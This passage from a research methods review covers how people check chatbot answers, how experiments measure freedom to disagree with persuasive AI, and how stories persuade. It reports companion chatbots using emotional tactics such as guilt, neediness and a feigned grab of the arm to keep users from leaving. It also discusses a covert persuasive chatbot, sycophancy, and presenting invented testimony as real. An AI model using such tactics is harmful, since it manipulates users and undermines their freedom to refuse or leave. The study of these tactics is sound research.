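Behaviour logs suggest that people seldom open the sources a chatbot provides. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of the answers. The instructions didn't mention references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of the nine, at about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking on them. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared several ways of displaying sources, and people in every group clicked through to the full text less than once per round on average.

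People may exaggerate how often they check, but comparing the 38% who say they always verify with these click rates can't show that they do. The 38% is a share of people describing their everyday use, often for work or study. The click rates count actions by a few students on assigned questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and a student who already knew the answer had little reason to click.

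A better comparison uses statements and logs from the same people. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three, chosen at random. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a web search button or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the addresses of the pages they visited.

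Most people either checked every time or not at all. Eighty-two participants consulted websites other than AI tools on all six questions, 63 on none, and 54 on only some. Yet when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some of them may have consulted AI tools on some questions and not others, which these counts exclude. Even so, many people seem to have described their checking as more selective than it was.

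The 145 participants who checked websites on every question or on none have a checking index of 0 for those sources. In the whole sample, whether the chatbot was right did not predict whether people visited a website (coefficient 0.02, p = 0.92). People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit a website. People were more likely to visit one when they thought the question was hard for the chatbot, but this belief was a poor guide because it led them to reject correct answers as well as wrong ones.

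Checking websites did not predict accuracy either. The researchers had picked questions on which online sources mislead or conflict. For example, bottlenose dolphins were the first non-primates shown to recognise themselves in a mirror, but a later study of elephants became more famous, and several sources wrongly credit the elephants. A participant who looked this up could become more confident in the wrong answer. Blanchard and colleagues therefore recommend recording attempted and successful verification separately. Researchers can do this by asking participants what they found, or by supplying sources whose contents the researchers know.

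### How an uncertainty display affected checking

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether showing an AI's uncertainty affects how people check its answers. They gave 192 Americans, mostly graduates, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with prepared AI answers, half of them wrong. To check an answer, participants could open its links or use a search panel. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word.

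People who saw an uncertainty score for each reasoning step clicked links on 20.4% of trials when the AI was wrong and 11.8% when it was right, a checking index of 8.6 points. They searched the web on 33.9% of trials when it was wrong and 15.7% when it was right, an index of 18.2 points. In the group without uncertainty scores, checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. This doesn't establish that the scores helped people focus their checks on wrong answers, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another can arise by chance. Researchers would have to test the difference between the two groups' indexes directly.

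The same display reduced checking overall. People searched on 24.7% of trials, compared with 34.2% without uncertainty scores, and clicked links on 31.8%, compared with 55.7%. (The 31.8% can't be reconciled with the separate rates of 20.4% and 11.8%, so the search figures are safer to use.) People who saw the display searched on wrong answers about as often as the other group searched on all answers. The display may therefore have mainly saved people from searching when the AI was right, which would be a benefit. But people may also have relied on it instead of checking. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed took an AI's high confidence to mean that it had already double-checked its answer.

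Accuracy was almost identical in the two groups, at 64.6% with the display and 65.7% without. The questions were hard enough that looking things up often didn't help. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right, no better than guessing.

These results also show a weakness of the index. It shrinks when people check very little. A group that searched on 4% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones would have an index of only 3 points. But its *d′*, which adjusts for the overall checking rate, would be about 0.6, the same as for the 33.9% and 15.7% above. Researchers who compare groups with very different checking rates should report both statistics.

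### Four ways to let people check

An experiment can only record the kinds of checking it allows participants to do. The DeepMind experiments on manipulation allowed none, by design. Researchers who want to observe checking have several options.

| Task | Cost to the participant | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links inside the chat | A few seconds | Hovers and clicks on each source | Misses checks made elsewhere, and the chatbot may supply one-sided sources |
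| Open web search | Up to several minutes | Addresses of pages visited | A visit doesn't show what someone read, and the page may be wrong |
| A second adviser | A click and some reading | Which claims people ask about | The adviser may repeat the first one's mistakes |
| Paying from a bonus | A few pence per claim | Which claims people will pay to check | Depends on the price and on the reward for being right |

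Clicks on a chatbot's links are easy to log and to match with particular claims, but counting only those clicks can miss nearly all the checking. In *The Decision to Verify*, the chatbot's answers included working links, yet the linked pages made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that people visited. A persuasive chatbot can also link only to pages that support its side, so opening its links isn't an independent check.

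Open web search is more realistic, but harder to record. Yazan and colleagues report that most people abandoned the survey after learning that they had to install a tracking extension, so those who stayed may have been unusual. Some may also have used another browser window to avoid tracking. A participant who opens a second chatbot might be checking a claim or asking the chatbot to answer the survey. Searching doesn't always help, either. Yazan and colleagues cite experiments on false news in which it made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

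Participants could consult a second adviser, either a person or another AI, by clicking a button beside each claim. Researchers would see which claims someone doubted and would control what the adviser said. An adviser that is always right would let them measure whether people seek help, and one that sometimes errs would also let them measure whether people accept its word too readily. If the adviser is another language model, it may have learned the same mistakes as the original chatbot, in which case its agreement proves little. Asking the original chatbot whether it is sure doesn't count as verification, because it isn't another source.

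Charging for checks gives people a reason to be selective. Suppose participants earn a reward for each claim they judge correctly and can pay to see a reliable fact-check. For someone who cares only about average earnings,

value of a check = reward × chance that one's present judgement is wrong

If a correct answer earns 20 pence, a check is worth 5 pence to someone who is 75% sure of their answer. Researchers can ask people how sure they are before offering the check, then see whether they buy it when it is worth more than its price. This separates two failures that look the same in a log. Someone who is 99% sure of a falsehood and doesn't pay has misplaced confidence, while someone who is 60% sure and doesn't pay 5 pence is neglecting to check. However, people may treat spending a few pence differently from spending a few minutes, which is what checking usually takes in everyday life.

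The formula doesn't fully apply to the public goods game, because a purely selfish player would keep every token regardless of the promises and so gains nothing by checking them. Checks are valuable to players who want to contribute if others do, and the covert chatbot is most likely to exploit these players. Low demand for checks in this game could therefore mean either that players trust the chatbot or that they don't care what the others give.

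### Requiring or prompting checks

If an experiment requires participants to check every claim, both checking rates are 100% and the index is 0 for everyone. The experiment can then measure what people do with the results of a check, but not whether they would have checked without being required to. The 100% rate can also overstate how much people checked. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes a protocol for testing AI tools that help people verify claims, points out that making participants choose a source doesn't prove they read it.

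Prompts have a subtler effect, because participants who are told that some claims may be false learn that there are errors to find and that checking is part of the task. Asking them after each claim whether they checked it has much the same effect from the second claim onwards. All the experiments described here prompted people to some extent. Ouyang and Narechania told students to evaluate accuracy, Yazan and colleagues put a search button on every question page, and Villavicencio and colleagues acknowledge that their prominent search tools may have drawn attention to verification. People might check less in ordinary use, or more when the answer affects their own health or money.

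Researchers who want to know whether people check claims unprompted should make checking possible without recommending it, and save all questions about checking until the end. They still have to disclose any logging in the consent form, but they can describe it as a record of activity during the study. To test a reminder to check, they can give it to a separate, randomly chosen group. To learn whether reminders build a lasting habit, they would need to test that group again later, with new claims and no reminder.

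In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues review, general warnings that an AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. One such warning made no detectable difference to how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. But descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail helped people detect errors. Most people already know that AI makes mistakes, so the main difficulty may be knowing which claims to check.

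### Finding out what checking does

Comparing people who checked a persuasive chatbot's claims with people who didn't can't show on its own whether checking protected them. Suppose those who checked moved 4 points towards the chatbot's position and the others moved 12. Those who checked may have been more suspicious or better informed to begin with, and might have moved only 4 points without checking. The comparison can also understate the benefit of checking. If people check mainly when a claim is hard to judge, those who check may make more mistakes even though checking helps them.

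*The Decision to Verify* found that people who generally consulted more AI sources answered more questions correctly (p < 0.001), but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual (p = 0.98). The advantage seems to have come from other traits or behavior of these people, not from the extra consultations. Comparing people with themselves removes stable differences such as education, but it doesn't give a causal estimate, because people chose which questions to check.

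Researchers can't randomly decide who checks without forcing some people to do it, but they can randomise how long checking takes. For example, everyone could have the same button for looking up a claim in an independent source, labelled with a 2-second wait for one group and a 40-second wait for the other. Since the waiting time is random, the groups are alike on average in trust and knowledge.

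Say that 50% of the fast group look up a false claim and 20% of the slow group do, and that 46% of the fast group end up believing it, compared with 55% of the slow group. Making checks faster has lowered belief by 9 points. If the waiting time affects belief only by changing who checks, the whole reduction comes from the extra 30% who checked because it was quick. The effect of checking on those people is therefore

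(46% − 55%) / (50% − 20%) = −9 / 0.30 = −30 points

This estimate applies only to people who check when checking is quick but not when it is slow. It excludes the 20% who would check in either case and the 50% who wouldn't check even when it was quick. It also assumes that nobody would check only when it is slow.

The assumption most likely to fail is that waiting time affects belief only through checking. If one group had links and the other had none, the links themselves could change what people believed. One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed said that a link made it seem as though the AI had done research. Giving both groups the same button largely avoids this problem. The difference in waiting time must also substantially change how often people check. If the two checking rates differed by only 3 percentage points, the calculation would divide any chance difference in belief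 by 0.03, making it about 33 times larger.

Researchers can vary how long a check takes from claim to claim for each participant, which gives more data and shows whether people reserve slow checks for false claims. But someone who catches the chatbot in one lie may then doubt everything else it says, so an experiment on overall attitude change should keep the checking time the same throughout each conversation. In either design, researchers should repeat the calculation for true claims to see whether checking has made reliance better calibrated or only made people more sceptical.

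## Measuring freedom to disagree

A player who looks up the covert chatbot's promises and learns that nobody made them can contradict the chatbot, keep the tokens or end the chat, but only if they are free to disagree. This freedom has four parts:

- *Option*: the person can refuse, and refusing costs them nothing.
- *Knowledge*: the person knows that.
- *Voice*: the person can tell the AI that they disagree, without the AI making them pay for it.
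- *Exit and reversal*: the person can leave the conversation, and can undo the decision afterwards.

An experiment can easily provide some of these and not others. If researchers pay everyone in full but mention this only deep in the consent form, participants have the option to disagree without knowing it. If participants read a written message they can't answer, they are free to refuse but have no voice.

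No validated instrument covers all four parts. The established questionnaires measure feelings, such as anger or a sense of lost control, which are at best indirect evidence of what a person could have done.

Researchers can test for the option to disagree without asking participants anything. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* used a similar approach on six commercial companion apps. GPT-4o played a user, exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. Before recruiting anyone, experimenters could likewise send scripted refusals to their own chatbot and count how often it accepts a refusal, repeats its request or adds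 pressure.

Researchers should test what participants knew about leaving early with a question that has a correct answer, such as "What would have happened to your payment if you had ended the chat early?", rather than with a rating. They should ask it after the decision, since people would learn from an earlier question that leaving was possible.

### Reactance and its scales

Most research on resistance to pressure builds on a theory that the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966. In this theory, people who believe they are free to do something become motivated to restore that freedom when someone threatens it, a motivation Brehm called *reactance*. They may do the forbidden thing, want it more than before or become hostile toward whoever made the threat. The reaction should be stronger when the freedom matters more to them and when the threat is more severe. Persuasion can therefore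 backfire. For example, a player told "you must contribute" might keep more tokens than one told nothing.

The theory implies that people feel reactance only if they believe they have a freedom and perceive a threat to it. A player who never realised they were allowed to keep the tokens should therefore feel no reactance.

Reactance is a motivation, so researchers can't observe it directly. In 2005 Dillard and Shen proposed measuring it as a combination of anger and counterarguing, and measuring its cause, perceived threat to freedom, separately. The threat items include "The message threatened my freedom to choose" and "The message tried to pressure me." The anger items ask how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated people felt. To measure counterarguing, researchers have people list the thoughts they had during the message, and coders count the ones that oppose it. Some experimenters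 replace the list with rating questions, which are quicker but depend on people remembering how much they argued in their heads.

The threat scale also contains the item "The message tried to manipulate me." A study that reports both threat to freedom and perceived manipulation will find them related partly because participants answered the same question twice. Researchers who want to compare the two should leave that item out of the threat score.

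Counterarguing is hard to interpret because it can show either that participants felt pressured or that they were exercising their freedom to disagree. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people about the chatbot's aim, open disagreement doubled, and it would be odd to conclude that the informed participants were less free. Researchers should therefore report anger and threat scores separately from counterarguing instead of averaging them all into one reactance score.

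### Scales of perceived autonomy

Autonomy scales measure whether people feel that their actions are their own. Many draw on self-determination theory, which treats autonomy as a basic psychological need alongside competence and relatedness to others. *Development and Validation of a Basic Psychological Needs Scale for Technology Use* presents a 12-item scale with three items on autonomy. It reports four studies that tested the scale on 821 people and covered voice assistants, exoskeletons, chatbots and social robots.

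A high autonomy score is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that the person could have refused. People can feel wholehearted about a choice that a chatbot steered them into, especially if they never noticed the steering.

Chen, Slade and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control*, argue that earlier research treated these two complaints about autonomous technology as one. They developed a scale for each and tested both scales on self-driving cars and on systems that shop for people. Perceived loss of autonomy mattered more for shopping, where choices are personally meaningful, while perceived loss of personal control mattered more for driving.

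The distinction could be useful in persuasion research, because someone might control every step of a conversation and still feel that the conclusion wasn't theirs. But Chen and colleagues studied machines that take over a task, whereas a persuasive chatbot tries to influence a choice the person still makes, so researchers would have to rewrite the items and validate them again.

### How a chatbot's tone affects perceived threat

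*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) tested whether the style of a chatbot's advice affects reactance. The researchers asked 158 Americans to imagine being someone who ought to change a habit but doesn't plan to, such as a person with high blood pressure who is about to order fast food. Participants told a chatbot about the plan and received a one- or two-sentence correction written by GPT-4o. They then did the same with a second scenario.

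The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbot styles. The direct chatbot told people what they should and shouldn't do. The polite one suggested an alternative, sometimes after saying it respected their choice. The third used "verbal leakage", in which it made a criticism as if by accident and then corrected itself.

| Average rating (1–7) | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
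|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

Perceived threat differed by 0.90 standard deviations between verbal leakage and politeness, which is large for a change of wording, and by 0.77 between the direct and polite styles. Every average was still below the scale's midpoint of 4, so on average, people disagreed that the chatbot threatened their freedom. The analysis seems to have treated each person's two sets of ratings as if they came from different people, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

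All three chatbots left participants with the same options. Each conversation ended with the correction, so participants couldn't reply to it, and the choice of dinner was imaginary. The threat score therefore measured a reaction to tone. This is useful to anyone who writes a chatbot's messages, but it can't show whether a chatbot would accept a refusal.

The polite chatbot also got the highest rating for persuasiveness. If that holds for real decisions, a designer who wants more influence has a reason to lower the threat score, and a low score could mean that the persuasion is working.

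### Why people argue less with an AI

In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants were free to argue but did so less when they thought their partner was an AI. Tomaino and Jung had participants discuss a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue against the participant's initial position.

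Participants who believed they were talking to an AI disagreed less in the chat. They used fewer negations, fewer words like "but" and "however", and fewer statements defending their own position. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino reports the direction of these differences but not their size, so we can't tell whether they would matter much outside the laboratory.

The proposed explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see an AI's position as fixed, so they don't bother to argue with it. On this account, not arguing leaves them with a weaker defence of their own view, because arguing makes people come up with reasons for what they already believe.

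Three other experimental conditions support this. Tomaino reports that when the researchers told participants the AI could be persuaded, participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when participants had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. When participants only read a message and couldn't reply, the AI had no advantage over a human.

A rival explanation is that people lower their guard with AI because they don't suspect a motive. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to opposing messages that carried an AI label. They considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading than a person. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Tomaino's study, where AI had no advantage when participants couldn't answer the message.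 Gallegos and colleagues also found no significant difference between AI and human labels on written policy messages. Each explanation could be true of different subjects.

The AI advantage may not be general either. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports an experiment in which conversations with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI. Evidence may matter more when people discuss a conspiracy theory than when they discuss the best time to exercise, where they have little to judge by except each side's reasons.

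People who see no point in arguing with an AI may also be right. MIT Sloan describes a study of Boston Consulting Group employees who questioned a language model's suggestions for a business case. The harder they pushed, the more strongly the model defended its original answer. People can object to a chatbot like that, but their objections only prolong the argument.

### Trying to say goodbye

The companion experiment tested what happens when people try to leave. In a preregistered study, 1,161 Americans chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, then had to send one of three prepared farewell messages. The researchers told them that after Jessie's reply they could end the conversation or carry on for as long as they wanted. A prominent button for ending the chat appeared with the reply, but it led to a pop-up asking them to confirm. Participants could stay for up to ten more minutes.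 The researchers paid a small bonus for the extra time but didn't mention it beforehand, so it gave no one a reason to stay.

Only Jessie's reply to the farewell differed between the six groups. One group got a friendly goodbye, and the other five each got a different tactic copied from the commercial apps. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment with 1,137 people. They read a short exchange that used one of the same five tactics or a plainer goodbye, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

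| Reply to the farewell | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user by the arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Surprise: "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
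| Neediness: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the chat significantly longer than the ordinary goodbye did, even though participants had just read that they were free to leave. A chatbot can therefore delay people who know they can leave.

The averages probably hide a lot of variation. In every group except the one that got the hook, the standard deviation of the number of extra messages was larger than the average, which suggests that many people left immediately and a few stayed for a long time. The share of participants who left without sending another message would have been more informative. Participants also had to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave, although random assignment should have spread them evenly across the groups.

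The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. In 75.4% of these, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. In 42.8%, the person was polite about it. For example, one person whom Jessie had "grabbed" offered to come back after 8 p.m. Only 14.8% reacted negatively.

A count of extra messages includes people who were trying to leave, because someone who answers a plea to stay with another goodbye has sent an extra message. In the researchers' analysis, anger was associated with more messages and more words but not with more time, which fits short, irritated replies. This is only a correlation, but it is a good reason not to treat "engagement" as willingness to continue. Enjoyment explained none of the effects. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hook raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left enjoyment essentially unchanged.

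### Does the absence of reactance show that people were free?

Participants who felt no threat, got no angrier and raised few objections were not necessarily free to disagree. In the companion experiment, for example, the hook delayed people the longest of the five tactics, yet only 4.1% of the people who wrote back reacted negatively to it, and readers of the exchange were no more inclined to quit the app than readers of the plain goodbye.

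Readers did rate the hook as more manipulative than the plain goodbye, so at least some of them recognised the manipulation as outside observers, but they didn't seem to mind it. Reactance scales can therefore miss both pressure that people don't notice and pressure that they notice but don't resent. Pushy tactics produce anger, so judging chatbots by their reactance scores would tend to favour chatbots that manipulate subtly.

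Tomaino's experiments show another way the inference can fail. People will argue less with an AI they consider impossible to persuade, and the low counterarguing score will make the conversation look harmonious. The score shows only that they voiced little disagreement, not whether they could have voiced more. It also doesn't show that they were unfree, since they could still reject the AI's position or keep their own without explaining why. Researchers have to find out separately why they didn't argue more.

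A lack of freedom to disagree is hardest to detect when the AI already agrees with the person. John Locke describes a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he is glad to talk to. He stays willingly, but he isn't free to leave. Similarly, a player who always meant to contribute all 20 tokens will feel no threat from a chatbot that urges contributions, even if the chatbot would have nagged or shamed anyone who refused. A sycophantic chatbot should also score well on reactance measures, because it agrees with people and so its response to objections is never tested.

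One remedy is to look separately at people who initially disagreed with the AI. Tomaino's design goes further by having the AI always take the side opposite the participant's, so everyone had something to disagree with. In a public goods game, where the aim is fixed, researchers can ask players before the chat how much they plan to contribute and examine those who planned to give little.

High reactance doesn't show that people lacked freedom, either. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, participants who talked to the direct chatbot felt more threatened than those who talked to the polite one, even though both groups had the same freedom.

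### "But you are free"

Telling people that they may refuse can make them more likely to say yes. In the "but you are free" technique, a person makes a request and adds that the other person is free to decline. According to Cox and colleagues, Carpenter and Pascual compared this with a direct request and a polite one, and found that people considered it less threatening and complied more often.

Reactance theory explains this easily. A request threatens the freedom to say no, the added sentence restores it, and the person has less reason to resist. It is harder to decide whether the sentence makes people freer. If they hadn't realised they could refuse, it tells them something new. If they already knew, it adds no option and no information, and the rise in compliance comes from something else, such as feeling respected or wanting to return a courtesy.

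The definitions of manipulation don't settle whether using the sentence is manipulative. It is a true statement about the other person's rights, made openly, but the speaker may hide their reason for making it. On Klenk's account, if the speaker says it only because it raises compliance and doesn't care whether it helps the other person see their reasons, the speaker is manipulating them.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying two things. Before the chat, half the participants would read a prominent notice that refusing carries no penalty, and pass a short quiz on it. In each group, the chatbot would tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that they are free to refuse. Suppose the results were as follows.

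| Share who agree to donate | Chatbot doesn't mention refusing | Chatbot says they are free to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No notice beforehand | 30% | 42% |
| Notice and quiz beforehand | 31% | 41% |

The sentence raises donations by 12 points among people without the notice and by 10 points among people who already knew the information in the sentence. Informing people therefore can't explain most of the effect. If the increase had disappeared in the second group, the sentence would have worked mainly by telling people something new.

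Researchers could also vary how worthwhile the request is. If being reminded of their freedom helps people think for themselves, it should increase agreement with a worthwhile request more than with a worthless one. If it increases agreement with both equally, the reminder is making people more compliant without helping them judge the request.

A change in compliance doesn't by itself show whether people were more or less free to disagree. This matters when comparing the covert chatbot with the open one, which tells players that they can disagree or leave. Honesty requires some such statement, but telling people they can refuse is also an old sales technique, and it may account for part of the open chatbot's cooperation gain. A researcher who credits the whole gain to honest argument could therefore overstate the argument's effect. Giving every group the same statement in the instructions,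 rather than through the chatbot, would remove this difference.

### Coding disagreement in transcripts

Researchers can code what people said in the transcripts with software or by hand. Software can count negations and contrast words, as in Tomaino's experiments. This takes little effort and applies the same rules to every group, but it also counts the "but" in "I doubted it at first, but you're right," where the person is agreeing. Human coders make fewer mistakes of this kind. In the companion experiment, two coders agreed closely on whether people had been polite, curious or negative, or had repeated that they wanted to leave. Coders shouldn't know which group a conversation came from, and should record separately whether the person disputed a fact, rejected the recommendation or asked to stop.

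Researchers should also code the chatbot's reply to each objection. Two people may each object three times, one to a chatbot that acknowledges the objections and one to a chatbot that repeats itself more insistently, like the one the consultants dealt with. Counting objections would not distinguish these cases, although only the first person's objections received much consideration. A simple measure is the share of objections after which the chatbot acknowledges the point or accepts the refusal.

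A count of objections can't distinguish people who agree from people who keep quiet. Researchers can get closer by asking participants after the chat, in a questionnaire that the chatbot can't see, to list every objection they had. They can then calculate

share voiced = objections raised in the chat / all objections the person had

Someone who raises their only objection scores 100%, and someone who raises one of four scores 25%, although each transcript contains one objection. People with no objections have no score, so researchers should report how many such people there were.

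Tomaino's explanation suggests a weakness in this measure. If people come up with reasons by arguing, those who kept quiet will have thought of fewer objections, and the share of objections voiced will be too high. Asking for objections before the chat would avoid this, but would also prepare people to resist. The best compromise is probably to ask a random subset beforehand and check whether this changes their behavior.

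### Private and visible refusal

People may go along with a chatbot because it, or someone else, will see what they choose. Researchers can test this by telling some players, chosen at random, that the chatbot will see and comment on their contribution, and telling the others that it won't. Being watched may raise contributions even when nobody has argued for contributing more, so the comparison also needs players who had no persuasive chatbot. Suppose the average contributions are as follows:

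| | Choice hidden | Choice visible |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 10.0 tokens | 11.0 tokens |
| Persuasive chatbot | 10.5 tokens | 13.0 tokens |

The cooperation gain is 2.0 tokens when the chatbot can see the player's choice and 0.5 when it can't. So 1.5 tokens, or three-quarters of the gain, depend on the chatbot seeing the choice. If every choice had been visible, the full 2.0 tokens would have looked like persuasion.

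A gain that persists when choices are private is better evidence that players accepted the argument, but it could still come from lies they believed. Participants also need an honest explanation of what "private" means, because the researchers will still see their choices. Those who want to please the researchers may contribute for that reason.

### Leaving and taking it back

Leaving has no downside for participants only if it doesn't affect their pay, takes one click and doesn't require an explanation. The companion experiment came close, though its confirmation pop-up added a small obstacle and the exit button appeared only at the end. A study of persuasion could show the button from the first message and log when people press it, how many messages they send between first saying they want to stop and pressing it, and what the chatbot says during that time.

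Participants may leave before the researchers have measured anything. Paying them for the final questionnaire instead of for the chat reduces this problem, because someone who leaves the chat after one minute still has a reason to answer. The analysis should then include every participant in their assigned group. Dropping those who left early would exclude the people who resisted most and make the chatbot look more persuasive than it was.

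Paid participants have a good reason to leave any chat early, so the share who leave a persuasive chatbot means little without a comparison. If 30% leave it and 28% leave a neutral one, most of those who leave probably just want to finish quickly. A low departure rate doesn't prove that people felt able to leave, so researchers still need to quiz participants on whether leaving would have carried any penalty.

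Reversal measures whether people stand by a decision once the chatbot is gone. In a donation experiment, the researchers could hold the money for a week and then invite everyone, including those who gave nothing, to set the amount again in private. Everyone should have to enter a choice, because most people would ignore the invitation if they could, and their inaction would look like satisfaction with their original decision.

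Suppose 30% of people donate after a neutral chat and 50% after a persuasive one. A week later, 10% of the first group's donors and 30% of the second group's withdraw their donations, and nobody else changes their mind. The shares fall to 27% and 35%, so the gain shrinks from 20 percentage points to 8. Comparing the final shares of the two whole groups is sounder than comparing withdrawal rates among donors, because the persuasive chatbot has changed who donates.

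People may take money back because they resent being pressured, because they have forgotten the arguments or because they have an unexpected bill. Bills should affect both groups equally. To distinguish resentment from forgetting, researchers could ask people why they took their money back and include a chatbot that argues for the same charity without pressure. If people who donated after talking to that chatbot take their money back as often as those who were pressured, forgetting is the more likely explanation.

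Researchers also have to decide when to tell participants that they can change their minds. Announcing it at the start gives participants more freedom, but may make them give more casually because they can take the money back. Offering it as a surprise afterward doesn't affect the first decision, but it means participants believe during the chat that their choice is final. Randomly assigning the timing would show how much it matters. In a four-player public goods game, researchers would have to delay everyone's earnings until the last player had confirmed, because each withdrawal reduces what the other three receive.

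## When the intervention is a story

Researchers who want a chatbot to raise contributions in the public goods game can have it tell a story instead of making an argument. It could tell players about Maria, who kept all her tokens in an earlier session, saw her partners earn far less than she did and wished she had shared. A story like this contains no request and few factual claims, so players have little to refuse or look up. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, describe a narrative as a connected series of events, typically involving characters whose actions have causes and consequences, and use "story" and "narrative" interchangeably.

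### How stories persuade

*Transportation* is absorption in a story. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) describes it as a state in which attention, mental images and feelings all focus on the story's events. The paper suggests that transportation could change beliefs in several ways. Absorbed readers may be less willing or able to argue with what they read, and the events may feel more like something they have lived through. They may also grow attached to the characters and so give more weight to what the characters think.

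Their Transportation Scale has 15 items, which people answer from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Four of the items ask how vividly the reader pictured particular characters or objects. The others include:

- "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it."
- "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended."
- "The narrative affected me emotionally."
- "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative." (reverse-scored)

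*Identification* means imagining oneself as a character and taking on that character's feelings and goals. Someone can be absorbed in a story as an onlooker without identifying with anyone in it.

In *Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood*, Slater and Rouner (2002) proposed that absorption in a story and responses to its characters suppress counterarguing when the story's message conflicts with the audience's views. Moyer-Gusé (2008) extended this idea to other kinds of resistance, including reactance and people's belief that a risk doesn't apply to them.

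Green and Brock tested their theory with "Murder at the Mall", which they adapted from a true account. In it, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. Among 97 students, the more absorbed readers thought stabbings were more common and tended to favour tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, although the story states neither conclusion. The difference on restrictions was only marginally significant.

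This comparison can't establish that absorption changed anyone's mind, because some other trait could make people both more absorbed and more fearful. A later experiment is better evidence because it manipulated absorption. Students read a story about a starving boy and his dog, either normally or while looking for words too hard for a fourth-grade reader. Looking for hard words lowered average absorption from 63.8 to 59.0 on a scale from 15 to 105. It also lowered agreement with beliefs that fitted the story, such as those about loyalty, from 4.86 to 4.65 out of 7. People who read an unrelated story or none averaged 4.50. However, the students who looked for hard words remembered slightly less of the story, and the difference in beliefs was no longer significant when the analysis adjusted for memory test scores (p = 0.10).

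The evidence on counterarguing only partly fits the theory. In *Explaining the Effects of Narrative in an Entertainment Television Program*, Moyer-Gusé and Nabi showed 367 students either a teen drama or a non-narrative programme about the difficulties of teenage pregnancy. Among the drama's viewers, those who identified with the characters argued less with it, as expected, but those who were more absorbed argued more. Counterarguing also didn't predict viewers' intentions to have safer sex. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi suggest that absorbed viewers may have been arguing with the characters' decisions, as they might with a friend's.

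Ratcliff and Sun, in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, pooled 15 comparisons from nine experiments. Stories met less resistance than other messages on average, but the difference was small. Some stories probably persuade partly by lowering resistance, but researchers can't assume that this explains the effect of a particular story.

### Lowered scrutiny, or a reason in its own right?

One argument against persuasive stories is that absorbed readers raise fewer objections, and that influence that works by preventing objections bypasses people's reasoning. On this view, a story is a suspect way to persuade even if everything in it is true. Green and Brock note that stories could be useful to speakers who lack credibility or good arguments.

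Defenders can reply that a story conveys what an experience is like, which is itself a reason. Someone deciding whether to donate a kidney can learn the complication rate from a leaflet, but a former donor can describe the weeks after surgery. A listener who disputes every sentence may miss the point, so holding back objections for a while can be part of paying attention. There is some support for this in medicine. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, reviewed 30 systematic reviews and found that patients' stories helped medical decision-making more than statistics or information without stories did.

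The two sides are partly discussing different beliefs. "Murder at the Mall" may teach readers something about sudden loss, but one killing is almost no evidence of how often people get stabbed. A true story can therefore give readers good reason for one belief while encouraging another that it doesn't support.

Maria's story could come in three versions with almost identical words:

- *True testimony*: Maria exists and gave this account. Players learn that keeping the tokens can feel worse than they expected. But if the researchers interviewed 200 players and picked the only one with regrets, players would get a false idea of what usually happens, although every word was true.
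- *Labelled fiction*: the chatbot says that Maria is invented. Nobody vouches for her regret, so players have to judge from their own experience whether it rings true.
- *Invented testimony*: the chatbot presents the invented Maria as a real player. Players think they have heard from a witness, but there isn't one.

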